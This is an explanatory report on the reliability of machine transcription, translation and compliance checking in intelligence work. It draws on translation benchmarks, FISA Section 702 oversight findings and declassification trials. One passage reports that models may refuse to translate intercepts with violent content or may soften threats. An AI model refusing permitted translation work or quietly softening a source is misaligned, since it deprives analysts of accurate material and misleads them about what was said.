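Every index entry and filter score for the port call was based on an English text of a conversation held in another language. Software produces such texts cheaply, and for clean material in major languages the best are now about as good as a commissioned human translation. Software is much less dependable with dialect on a poor line. How much this matters depends on whether an officer uses the text to decide what to read next or to quote the speaker's words against them.

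### From sound to an English summary

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures which frequencies are strong in each, and computes the most likely sequence of words from both the sound and what people usually say. On a bad line, the sound rules out fewer words, so the program relies more on what people usually say and tends to write something plausible.

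The system also has to work out who is talking. Diarisation divides the recording by voice and labels each speaker's stretches, for example as A or B. Speaker identification then compares each voice with stored samples, usually by representing both as vectors. A different handset or a brother with a similar voice can produce a wrong match.

A translation model turns the transcript into English, and a language model may then shorten the translation to a few lines. Some newer systems translate audio directly into English, which removes one source of error but leaves no transcript for a linguist to check.

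Suppose the freight agent in the port call also asks who will meet the ship. The harbourmaster answers in his own language that Samir, the crane driver, is not coming. The line crackles, and the speech recogniser drops the "not" and the first sound of the name.

| Step | Result, in English |
|---|---|
| What he said | Samir is not coming to the pier on Thursday |
| Transcript | Amir is coming to the pier on Thursday |
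| Translation | Amir will be at the pier on Thursday |
| Summary | Amir to attend Thursday's arrival |
| Index entry | Links the call to Amir, a naval missile officer already on file |

Each step after transcription is correct given the text it received, but the error becomes more convincing because the index entry now matches an existing file. An analyst who reads only the summary can't tell that the recording crackled.

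### How researchers score the errors

The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate. Researchers compare the machine's transcript with a careful human one of N words, and count the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If we treat the English words in the table as the originals, the transcript has one substitution and one deletion in nine words, an error rate of 22 per cent. A nine-minute call contains perhaps 1,350 words, and if these were its only errors, the rate for the whole call would be 0.15 per cent, an outstanding result. The rate would have been the same if the transcript had dropped "the" and "on" instead, which would have done no harm.

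For translation, the best-known automatic measure is BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences the machine's version shares with a human reference translation:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine's output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. B is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. If the reference is "Samir is not coming to the pier on Thursday", a translation that only leaves out "not" scores 68. The correct translation "On Thursday Samir will not be at the pier" scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers average BLEU over thousands of sentences, where such scoring errors partly cancel out, but it is a poor guide to whether a single sentence is right.

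Human ratings are slower but closer to what an analyst needs. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark each faulty stretch of a translation and use the marks to guide an overall score from 0 to 100 (*Beyond Prompts*, 2026). MQM, a related method, also has raters name the type of each error, but it computes the score from the marks. Researchers increasingly use language models to do the rating.

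### Results for widely spoken languages

WMT (2026), an annual evaluation attached to a research conference, has people rate how well competing systems translate new texts. Its 2026 ratings cover 48 systems. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed those ratings for 16 language pairs and found that human translations from scratch ranked first. Machine drafts corrected by people ranked second or eighth, depending on how the scores are averaged.

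Kanojia and colleagues had also entered the evaluation themselves. Seven models translated each document, and a program picked one version. The human scores for those versions varied considerably with the type of material.

| Material | Average human score (0–100) | Segments scoring below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Software text | 87 | 6% |
| News | 83 | 8% |
| Social media | 69 | 20% |
| Speech (automatic transcripts of videos) | 63 | 30% |

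Much of the drop on speech came from the weaker models. Spoken documents averaged 80 when the program had picked a version by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 53 when it had picked one by any of the five smaller open models. Gemini scored about 78 on that second group of documents. Human translators scored 83 on the smaller set of speech they translated. On this evidence, an agency that chose a small open model for its low running cost would get worse results mainly on speech.

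Even good systems make serious mistakes on the 2026 texts, which are harder than earlier ones. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, reports human ratings of one strong system, though not the company's best. Raters marked at least one major error in 24 per cent of the segments it translated, up from 16 per cent on the 2024 texts. The rate was 12 per cent for Italian, 35 per cent for Arabic and 37 per cent for German. Segments vary a good deal in length, so these are not error rates per sentence.

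Other researchers have found machines ahead of people. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), machine systems beat the human reference translation on accuracy, although the ranking of systems changed with the rating method. *REBEAL* (2026) reports on earlier WMT campaigns, where the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but references came second, sixth, eighth and ninth in the 2024 campaigns. Tom Kocmi, one of WMT's organisers, told Slator, a trade outlet, that claims of human parity are unreliable and that human translators struggle with fatigue and time pressure. Both sets of results can be right, since machines can beat a tired translator paid by the word even though a careful one still came first in 2026.

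These results need adjusting for intelligence work, because American and British agencies mostly need translation into English, and none of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues analysed goes in that direction. Models are trained on far more English than any other language, so they probably write it better than they write Estonian. But a translation can still get the meaning of the original wrong, and good English can hide the error.

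### Languages with little training data

A language is low-resource if little digital text or transcribed speech exists to train a model on. The number of speakers is a poor guide, since some languages with tens of millions of speakers have little text online. Until recently, machine translation for most low-resource languages was barely usable.

That has changed for written text. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, compares dozens of systems. The table shows the average grades that two language models gave the translations, on a scale of 0 to 100.

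| Test | GPT-6.1-Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Microsoft Translator | Gemma 4 E4B (small, open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to and from major languages | 95 | 95 | 89 | 88 |
| English to and from 64 lower-resource languages | 94 | 95 | 79 | 68 |
| WMT 2026 texts | 89 | 89 | 67 | 65 |
| Mandarin to and from Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese | 92 | 91 | 56 | 32 |

The leading models' scores barely fall on the lower-resource languages, while the small model's score falls by 20 points. The first two rows rest on FLORES-200, a public collection of sentences from encyclopaedia, news and travel pages. It has been online for years, so some models may have been trained on it, and none of it resembles a telephone call. The last row is also less certain than it looks, because a different machine judge gave the two leading models only 72 and 70. Both methods put the big models ahead, but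 their scores differ enough to leave it unclear whether a Uyghur translation by one of them is excellent or merely serviceable.

### Dialects and bad lines

Arabic is the best-documented hard case. News broadcasts and the largest collections of transcribed speech use a standard form of the language, but people talk to each other in dialects that have no agreed spelling. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 21 teams worked on dialect speech under deliberately realistic conditions. The organisers used Whisper, an older general-purpose speech recogniser, as the baseline.

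| Recording | Word error rate, Whisper | Word error rate, best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reduced to half the sampling rate of an ordinary telephone line | 81% | 43% |
| Mixed dialects from six countries, unlabelled | 58% | 44% |
| Tunisian speech mixed with French and English | 89% | 14% |

Error rates above 40 per cent overstate the damage a little. A transcript that spells a dialect word in one acceptable way counts as wrong if the reference spells it in another. Sullivan and colleagues could measure this effect for only one letter, the hamza, where it caused about 2 per cent of the errors, and they treat that figure as a minimum. On the low-quality audio, the best entry got only 20 per cent of characters wrong, so many of its faulty words were nearly right. Such a transcript may be good enough to identify a topic, but probably not a name.

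The Tunisian result is the most encouraging. The general-purpose model failed almost completely on sentences that mixed three languages, but teams that adapted their models to Tunisian recordings cut the error rate to a sixth. An agency that has a linguist transcribe some hours of its target's speech might see a similar gain. However, the adaptation has to match the speech. A program trained to recognise dialects was right 81 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of recording but only 29 per cent on new ones, where the best contestant reached 56 per cent.

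Translation of dialect speech into English was even worse. The winning system scored 14 on BLEU overall, with 27 for Jordanian, 7 for Mauritanian and 0.4 for Emirati. Only two teams entered, and the near-zero scores seem to reflect system failure more than the difficulty of the dialect, because the baseline also scored near zero on Egyptian, where the winner scored 20. The gap between Jordanian and Mauritanian also appears in written text, so sound alone doesn't explain it. *Rosetta at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) reports one team's results on translating written dialogue, with scores of 33 for Jordanian and 12 for Mauritanian on a variant of BLEU.

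The contest also tested whether systems could extract details such as names and dates directly from Tunisian speech, as an automatic index must. The better of the two teams got 60 per cent of the labels wrong, and 94 per cent when the exact words also had to match. Most entrants adapted specialised or open models, and the largest commercial models might well have done better, but the systems tested are still the sort that an agency could run on its own hardware today.

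### Slang, code words and things left unsaid

People on intercepted calls often know each other well, and some suspect that someone is listening. Public tests cover some of the ways this affects how they talk. Models can handle mixed languages with the right training data, as the Tunisian result shows. Slang is harder, and it probably explains part of the lower scores for social media in the 2026 WMT ratings. Cohere's team found in early testing that its model struggled with tone, formality and idiom, so they built a training set of 50,000 idiomatic sentences to improve it. Slang also changes quickly, so a model trained on last year's slang can miss a new word for a pistol.

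Code words are a different problem, because even a perfect translation leaves them intact. If two speakers have agreed to call missiles "refrigerators", the correct English is "refrigerators". Someone still has to notice that a naval port is unlikely to need forty refrigerators. A language model may notice this if it has the rest of the file, but public evaluations of translation don't test for it.

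Machine translation handles deliberate ambiguity worse than it handles code words. A word that could mean a consignment or a delegation may be ambiguous on purpose. A linguist would write one meaning and note the other, but a translation model normally gives one without indicating that another was possible. Users can instruct the model to list alternatives, but standard scoring doesn't reward this because it grades a single version of each text. There seems to be no public measurement of how often models flag the ambiguities that matter.

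Meaning can also depend on who is speaking. "Uncle" may be a relative, a respectful address or the head of a network, and only the people who go to "the usual place" know where it is. A linguist who has listened to the harbourmaster for two years knows how he talks when he is joking. A model could gain some of that knowledge if the agency supplied his earlier calls, since today's models can take in a great deal of text at once. No public test has shown whether a model would use the calls as well as she does, because agencies cannot publish them.

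Models may also refuse to translate an intercept, because developers train them to avoid violent or criminal content, which may make up most of the text. The 2026 conference programme, in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists a new set of test cases for refusals, invented content and output that continues beyond the source. A translation that softens a threat would be more dangerous than a refusal, because the user would see a refusal but might not notice the softening.

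### Translating to find, and translating to quote

Linguists call a rough translation a gist, and it is meant to help someone decide whether an item deserves proper attention. Politico reported that the CIA had tested AI for translation. Producing gists was probably a large part of what the agency had in mind, though no public account gives the details.

IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funder, built a programme around this use in 2017. It was called MATERIAL, for Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language. A user typed a query in English. The system had to find relevant documents and recordings in a language such as Swahili, Tagalog or Somali, then show an English summary from which the user could judge whether each one was relevant. IARPA gave the teams fairly small amounts of translated text and transcribed speech, and it announced some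 languages late, so that teams had to build those systems quickly. It scored the searches by a formula that penalised misses and false alarms together:

query value = 1 − (share of relevant items missed + β × share of irrelevant items returned)

If β is 40, a system that misses 30 per cent of the relevant items and returns 0.5 per cent of the irrelevant ones scores 0.5. Returning 1 per cent of the irrelevant items lowers the score as much as missing 40 per cent of the relevant ones. This heavy penalty reflects how quickly false alarms overwhelm a reader when relevant items are rare.

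By 2019, SARAL, a system from a team led by the University of Southern California, had the best end-to-end results in the programme. Today's models have overtaken the programme's translation software, so the approach now matters more than the ranking. Teams found that a search could succeed without a good translation. Some kept several possible transcriptions and translations of each word in the index, so a query for "crane" could find a recording even when the speech recogniser had ranked another word first. Many current tools pass only the best transcript to the next step, which is convenient but removes this protection against errors.

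A gist can contain many errors and still do its job. The false entry about Amir would at least have brought the port call to an analyst. If she then quotes the machine's sentence in a report, every word has to be right. Suppose a report quotes three machine-translated passages, and each has a 24 per cent chance of a major error, the rate in Cohere's test. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passage is seriously wrong is 56 per cent:

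1 − 0.76³ ≈ 0.56

The quotation should therefore come from a linguist who has heard the recording, and the file should include the original words beside the English. This matters most when the text is a reason to act against someone.

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. The post was a photograph of him next to a bulldozer at the settlement where he worked, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Yotam Berger reported in Haaretz that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police questioned the man for several hours on suspicion of incitement, then realised the mistake and released him. Attackers had used heavy vehicles before, so the photograph seemed to confirm the translation, just as the file on Amir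 seemed to confirm the summary. A current model would probably translate the greeting correctly. But the police's mistake was to arrest a man over a translation that nobody had checked. Better translation makes such arrests rarer, but it also makes police more tempted to act without checking.

### What the available checks miss

Speech recognisers can attach a confidence score to each word, and separate programs can estimate a translation's quality without a human reference. Such scores help find badly garbled output but are far less useful for choosing among versions that all read well, as Kanojia and colleagues found when they used them to pick translations. A language detector flagged the chosen document as being in the wrong language in 154 of 3,277 cases, often because it was in fluent Russian instead of Kazakh or Belarusian, though nine of the 154 were false alarms in which the detector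 mistook Indonesian for Malay. Adding the detector to the selection process removed the wrong-language documents, but the main quality score had almost no correlation with later human ratings on text-only documents (0.07).

Asking a second model is a better check if that model makes different mistakes. When the researchers favoured translations that agreed with other models' versions, the wrong-language cases fell only from 154 to 87, because several models had made the same substitution and the method counted their agreement in its favour. A second model can also damage good translations. Two early versions of an editing step, in which GPT-5.5 corrected the chosen translations, rewrote more than 99 per cent of the documents and still left more than 20 in the wrong language.

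Machine judges are also biased. In Tencent's comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first on average when it was one of the two judges, but fourth under a judge from another company. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a machine judge that ranked human-corrected machine drafts first and human translation from scratch in the middle of the table. Its developers could not tell whether the corrected drafts were more polished or the judge favoured English-like sentence structure carried over from the source. It is still worth paying for a second model to read every gist, because the best evaluator in *Beyond Prompts* marked errors about as well as human experts at roughly a twentieth of the cost.

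Back-translation appeals to people who don't know the original language. A machine translates the English back into that language, and they compare the result with the transcript. This catches a "not" that the translator dropped, but not one that the speech recogniser dropped, because the transcript is already missing it. It also can't show whether the ambiguous word in the port call was translated correctly, because "delegation" and "consignment" both translate back to that same word.

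For much of what matters, the only check left is a linguist, and expert linguists' judgements vary. Tencent had ten professional annotators grade the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for a single translation typically differed from the average by about 16 points out of 100. When asked which of two translations was better, they agreed with a panel of senior experts 55 per cent of the time on average, though some of these choices may have been nearly arbitrary because the translations were close in quality. Human translations also contain errors. *REBEAL* found at least one marked error in 19 to 87 per cent of reference segments, depending on the language pair.

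A linguist reviewing a translation also needs the recording. If she receives only the transcript and the English, she can correct "delegation", but she cannot restore Samir's "not", because neither text contains it. Checking one quoted sentence against the recording takes only a few minutes if the system has kept the time at which each sentence begins.

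## Which compliance checks can a machine carry out?

Before the port report goes out, someone has to confirm that the agency was allowed to search for the freight agent's name, that each paragraph carries the right classification, that the endnotes cite real documents and that the argument meets the tradecraft standards. Software can do part of each check. It is good at checking things that are written down, such as dates and markings, but bad at assessing an officer's reasons or the quality of an argument.

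| Check | What software can test | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Whether an approval exists, whether the search matches it, whether a record is past its deletion date | Whether the search is necessary and proportionate; whether the reader needs an American's name |
| Classification and release | Whether every paragraph has a marking and the page carries the highest of them | Whether a sentence would expose a source; whether harmless facts become sensitive together |
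| Sourcing | Whether each endnote is complete and leads to an existing document; whether quotations match | Whether the source supports the sentence, and how credible it is |
| Tradecraft | Whether likelihood terms come from the fixed scale; whether a sentence mixes likelihood with confidence | Whether the alternatives are serious and the reasoning holds |

A language model can offer an opinion on anything in the right-hand column, but an agency can't assume that the opinion is correct.

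### Permission to search for an American

The best-documented legal check concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), under which American agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from US telephone and internet companies. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an ODNI estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also receive messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search for these without a warrant. Each search, or query, must be intended to retrieve foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to retrieve it, and rest on specific facts that make success reasonably likely.

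The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how the FBI's software enforces these rules. The software leaves Section 702 material out of a search unless the officer opts in. If she indicates that the search term identifies an American, she must enter a written justification, the name of the lawyer who approved the search and the date of approval. A drop-down menu asks whether the term falls into a sensitive category, such as politicians, journalists or religious organisations. Searches in some of these categories need the deputy director's approval. If she selects finding evidence of an ordinary crime as her only purpose, the system blocks the search.

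These controls check only what the officer enters, and most depend on her recognising that the person is American. Justice Department lawyers reviewed 10,667 queries that officers had labelled as searches for foreigners and found 149 that broke the rules. Sixty-four of these were actually searches for Americans, and officers had no approval for 57 of those.

The lawyers also reviewed 9,089 queries from the year to April 2025 that officers had labelled as searches for Americans. They found that 127 (1.4 per cent) broke the rules, and 68 of these failed the three-part standard.

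| Why the query failed the standard | Queries |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Search broader than the lawyer had approved | 13 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |

A search for a misspelt name fails because the officer has no facts about whoever that spelling identifies. Software that copied the search term and its limits from the approval form would probably have prevented most of the typing errors and overbroad searches, which account for 50 of the 68 cases. In most of the other 18, the officer lacked facts linking the search term to a suspect, or the suspect to a foreign power. A language model could flag a weak justification, but a lawyer would still have to decide whether the facts were enough.

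British law requires an intrusion to be necessary and proportionate, and that test is even harder to automate. A program can report how many people's messages a search would return and whether a narrower search is available, but a person has to decide whether the likely intelligence justifies reading the messages.

Masking an American's name in a report raises a similar problem. Software can find the freight company's name and replace it with "a US company", but some readers need the name to understand the report. Under FISA, information about a foreigner need only relate to a foreign intelligence purpose, while information about an American must be necessary to it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) notes that the agencies' procedures, which the court approved, lack specific guidance on applying this necessity test.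 Without that guidance, a programmer can't write a reliable check for whether a name is necessary.

Strict checks can also make officers too cautious, which error rates do not measure. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* cites FBI statistics showing that searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Several officials told the inspector general they worried that officers were not running searches they should.

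### The filter that nobody counted as a search

The FBI's recent query totals are also incomplete. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* reports that in August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of an "advanced filter function" in an FBI system. An officer looking at a foreign target's communications could open a list of people who had been in touch with the target, see how often each one appeared, and select a name to read that person's messages. The FBI did not count this as a query.

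In February 2025 the lawyers reported that selecting a name counted as a search. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court explains that it ran a new search of the raw collection, with that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting earlier results. The FBI switched the tool off. Until then, officers using it had probably not obtained approval or recorded their reasons, and the Justice Department had not audited the searches. The lawyers told the court they had no access to historical data showing whether the searches met the standard.

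Just Security concludes that the true number of searches for Americans in 2024 and 2025 is unknown. The article argues for a warrant requirement, but this conclusion doesn't depend on that argument. The 1.4 per cent error rate also leaves out searches made through the filter, because the reviewers examined queries that officers had labelled, and those searches had no label. The public record doesn't show whether those searches were all justified.

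AI agents could repeat this mistake on a larger scale. If an analyst asks an agent whom the harbourmaster has been dealing with, the agent may run dozens of searches, some on Americans' names. The agency has to decide beforehand which of these steps count as queries and make the software log them. The Justice Department took about six months to decide this for one filter.

The court's opinion also describes failures in software doing purely mechanical work. The FBI must generally delete unreviewed Section 702 material after about five years. A coding error in a 2020 update stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments, and the system kept 72,391,011 items from several kinds of FISA surveillance for too long. Staff opened 130,514 of them after the deletion date and passed on information from them 193 times. Another FBI program wrongly marked some messages as empty.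 The deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed and keep it longer, and the FBI cannot tell which marks came from the program.

The NSA had trouble with its reporting software. The agency must notify overseers within five business days when a target turns out to be American or in the United States. There were 63 late notifications in the three months before it began moving to a new reporting system, and 889 in the three months after.

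A separate NSA system automatically searched Section 702 data for identifiers that the agency was tracking under a presidential order, which defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. The government argued that its internal policies kept the two definitions aligned in practice, but the court was not fully persuaded and demanded more information. The searches might have been unlawful even if the software worked as designed, because its designers had assumed that the two legal standards matched.

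Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders remain in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The court had approved another year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). After that, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target unless Congress acts.

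The government has not published the March ruling. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the judge objected to tools agencies had created to help analysts process messages. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to conceal its misconduct. Members of both parties want to restore Section 702 before the new Congress takes office in January, possibly through the annual defence bill. Civil liberties groups want any renewal to require a warrant for searches for information about Americans. The dispute was still unresolved in early December.

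### When a newspaper summary becomes top secret

A program can easily confirm that every paragraph has a classification marking, and that a report marked for release to allies contains no paragraph marked off-limits to foreigners. Choosing the marking for a new sentence is harder, because a fact that is harmless alone may expose a source when it appears beside another fact.

Models can memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them later. ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore requires each agency's chief AI officer to decide whether there is a "reasonable potential" that a model will disclose or reconstruct classified material from its training or use. If there is, any text the model produces takes, by default, the highest classification and the most restrictive control markings of all that material.

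Suppose an agency has further trained a model on secret and top secret reports, some of which foreign partners may not see. An analyst asks the model to summarise a newspaper article about a port. By default the summary is classified top secret and barred from release to foreigners, even if everything in it comes from the newspaper. This is because the default depends only on what the model has been exposed to.

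The reason for this seemingly absurd result is that if the summary says the crane on pier fourteen can lift forty tonnes, a reader can't tell whether the figure came from the article or from a secret report in the training data.

The directive lets staff depart from the default marking for a particular output if established classification guidance warrants it. The analyst could compare the summary with the article, confirm that the summary adds nothing, and mark it unclassified if the agency's guidance supports that. The default also doesn't apply if the chief AI officer has decided that the model could not reveal data it has been exposed to. Its output then gets the same marking as comparable text written without AI.

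Software can apply the default rule easily if it has a complete list of the data the model has been exposed to. Applying the exception requires judgement, and an agency that wants to share AI summaries widely will have to apply it often. A second program could shorten the work by checking each statement in the summary against the article. It would probably be simpler to summarise newspapers with a model that has never been exposed to classified data.

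### Deciding which old secrets to release

The US State Department has published figures on automating declassification review, in which officials decide whether old documents can become public. It trained a model on decisions that reviewers made in 2020 and 2021 about confidential and secret cables from 1995 and 1996. The model then sorted more than 78,000 cables from 1997 into those to release, those to withhold and those a person had to read. Government Executive (2023) reports that the model agreed with human reviewers about 96 per cent of the time and reduced the manual work by up to 63 per cent. An official later put agreement at 97 to 99 per cent, according to FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*. The model cost about $400,000, Federal News Network reports.

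A single agreement rate doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. The department can later release a cable it wrongly withheld, but it can't recall one it has published. Slides published by the National Academies describe quality checks that treat withheld and released cables separately.

| Model's decision | Cables that people checked | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,587 | 99.9% |
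| Withhold | 1,427 | 86.9% |
| Withhold, second check | 405 | 58.1% |

Reviewers objected to one or two of the cables in the "release" sample. This is a very good result, but at that rate a release of 100,000 cables would include about 100 that a reviewer would have withheld. The model more often erred in the safer direction, withholding cables that reviewers would have released. The department attributed the 58.1 per cent to reviewers who had misread the declassification guidance. According to the slides, the problem was resolved after the department reinforced the policy with those reviewers.

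The State Department (2024) reports that the model had reviewed 450,000 cables by mid-2024. People still decide the uncertain cases, check samples and watch for changes in the cables' subjects. The American Historical Association warns that the historical context of the 1998 cables and the security concerns of 2023 differed from those in the training data. For example, a military base that nobody worried about in 2021 could be sensitive by 2023, and the model could not learn that from older decisions.

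The conditions also favoured automation, because the cables were about 25 years old and the department had two years of decisions on similar ones. An agency classifying the port report would deal with a live source and a situation that might have no close precedent.

Much less is known about the accuracy of a more prominent project. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told an industry conference that AI tools had helped release tens of thousands of documents about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Robert F. Kennedy. She said this was far quicker than the previous method, in which people looked at every page. CIO Dive's report of her remarks gives no error rate, and the remarks do not make clear how much of the material anyone read before its release.

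### Checking whether a source supports a sentence

Ordinary software can check compliance with many of directive 206's sourcing rules. A program can check that an endnote has all its required parts, follow the identifier to the document, and confirm that any quoted words appear there. It can't easily determine whether an earlier source exists, or whether the source descriptor fairly describes the harbourmaster's access.

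A language model can attempt the harder task of judging whether a source supports a sentence. A common method splits the draft into single claims and retrieves the cited passage for each one. The model then grades the support as full, partial or absent. ICD 505 makes this check easier by requiring agencies to keep AI output traceable to its inputs as far as practicable.

Such graders can be too lenient, however, as the one in the TREC evaluation was. A lenient grader can still find the worst citations, but an analyst may wrongly assume that any citation it does not flag is sound.

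### How a language model grades an argument

To check a draft against the tradecraft standards, an agency first has to turn each standard into narrow questions. For the standard on alternatives, it might ask whether the draft names another explanation, whether it gives evidence for and against that explanation, and whether it identifies what would change the judgement. The model receives one question at a time, along with the text of the standard, some graded examples and the draft. It quotes the sentences that decide the answer, explains its reasoning and gives a grade. An ordinary program then confirms that the quoted sentences are in the draft, because models sometimes invent quotations.

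In the port report, the model might usefully point out that the draft mentions the coastal radar but gives no reason for thinking it less likely than missiles. It would have more trouble detecting a plausible explanation the analyst had left out, especially if the evidence for it was in a file the model had not received.

The agency also needs to measure how often the grades are right. The share of drafts on which the model and the experts agree is misleading when most drafts pass. Kappa, the measure of agreement in the TREC relevance results, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement (pₒ) with the agreement expected by chance (pₑ):

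κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose experts pass 90 of 100 drafts. A grader that passes everything agrees with them 90 per cent of the time and has a kappa of 0. Another grader fails ten drafts, including five that the experts failed. It also agrees with the experts 90 per cent of the time, but its kappa is 0.44 and it catches half of the bad drafts. For the same reason, the State Department's 96 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of cables its reviewers withheld.

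Machines have had mixed results on other grading tasks. Language models agreed only weakly with the human assessor when judging relevance at TREC, but the best machine evaluator of translations roughly matched the experts. Grading an argument is probably closer to grading relevance, because both require deciding how much is enough.

Expert judgment is also an uncertain standard. A model trained to imitate the original reviewers might have approved all 19 reports that the CIA retracted or revised in 2026, while one trained to imitate the later ones might have rejected them. An agency can avoid part of this problem by planting faults in good drafts and counting how many the grader finds. For example, it could delete the paragraph on the radar, or change "probably" to "almost certainly" without changing the evidence.

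Analysts will also learn what the grader checks for. If a draft must include an alternative explanation, they will include one, but a weak one may be enough to pass.

### Scoring the AI system itself

Agencies can apply the same tradecraft standards to the AI systems that analysts use. In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) treat an AI system as if it were an analyst. Their scorecard, MAST, rates the system on each of directive 203's nine standards from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). It also suggests improvements and links them to stages of the system's development.

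For example, a tool that sorts reports by topic and summarises them can earn a "good" for separating information from judgement if it states how many reports a summary draws on, links to them, and comes with documents explaining its data and assumptions. It scores poorly on alternatives if it offers only one set of topics and summaries when the material is noisy or incomplete. Blasch and colleagues do not expect a tool with one function to meet all nine standards, so a low total does not necessarily mean the tool has failed.

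The paper applies the scorecard to three prototype systems, for tactical, operational and strategic work. These cases are notional and draw on user tests reported in earlier publications, so they illustrate how to fill in the scorecard but don't test whether it works. A proper test would show whether different people give the same system similar scores, and whether analysts make fewer mistakes with systems that score well.

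Good scores have also become easier to earn since 2021, because a current language model will add alternatives and caveats to almost any answer on request, even if they had no influence on how it reached the answer.

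## Which tasks can be delegated with limited risk?

The safest tasks to delegate to a machine are those where someone can easily check the output against an original that the agency still holds, and where a mistake does little harm before anybody spots it. Tagging news articles mostly meets both conditions, but drafting a key judgement does not. For much of the work in between, such as translation, the risk depends on how people use the output. Even sorting documents into folders involves some interpretation, so a machine that does only routine work can still influence what the analyst concludes.

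### Stages, levels and preferences

The usual starting point is a scheme that human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. They divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the choosing stage, they described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object. At level 10 it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

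In the port example, the speech recogniser works at the second stage. A chatbot that proposes the word "probably" works at the third, at about level 4, because the analyst can ignore it. Automating the early stages can be risky too, as the triage filter shows. A program that ranks all three thousand of the day's items lets the analyst read any of them, but one that shows her sixty and hides the rest has made 2,940 decisions that she never sees. That is close to level 10, even though the program seems to be a simple reading aid.

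Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, call this scheme the closest to their own work, but point out that it is mainly about performance, meaning what a machine can do, how reliably and at what cost. They wanted to know which tasks people would be willing to hand over, and proposed four factors:

- Motivation covers whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or thinks it valuable.
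- Difficulty covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes, and how confident people are that a human can do it.
- Risk covers whether someone must answer for a failure, how unpredictable the setting is and how much harm would follow.
- Trust covers whether the machine seems capable, whether it needs to explain itself and whether it acts in the person's interests.

Lubars and Tan then surveyed Americans on the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk about 100 tasks, ranging from cleaning the house to diagnosing cancer. Each participant rated a single task on these factors and chose one of four arrangements: the person works alone (scored 1), the person leads and the machine assists (2), the machine leads and the person assists (3), or the machine works alone (4). Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking somebody else to do it. Lubars and Tan kept 992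 responses, about five for each task in each version.

Most people wanted to lead and have the machine assist. None of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more, the cut-off for full automation. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0, and serving on a jury averaged 1.4. Belief in the machine's ability was the best predictor of how much people would hand over, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.59 in the two versions. None of the three risk components had a statistically significant correlation with willingness to delegate after correction for the number of comparisons, and the largest correlation was −0.14.

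If that pattern holds inside an agency, it should worry managers, because it suggests that people delegate work when they think the machine is good at it and take little account of what happens if it fails. As models improve, officers would then delegate more high-stakes work without anybody having decided that they should. But the survey is weak evidence for such a general claim. Participants disagreed a great deal about the same task, they were not analysts, and they answered years before anyone had used a modern language model. Their preferences for or against delegating a task also don't show whether delegating it is safe.

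### A list from inside the trade

SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), written with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, draws on workshops with technologists and intelligence practitioners in Washington and Canberra. It divides an analyst's work into six parts: triaging new information, researching and organising data, planning a product, drafting it, checking its tradecraft and dealing with policymakers. It predicted that machines would first take over translation, database upkeep and charts, and later answer policymakers' questions more directly. The participants thought the models of the time could not match an expert's intuition for connections between scattered facts. Models have improved enormously since then, so they are presumably better at this now.

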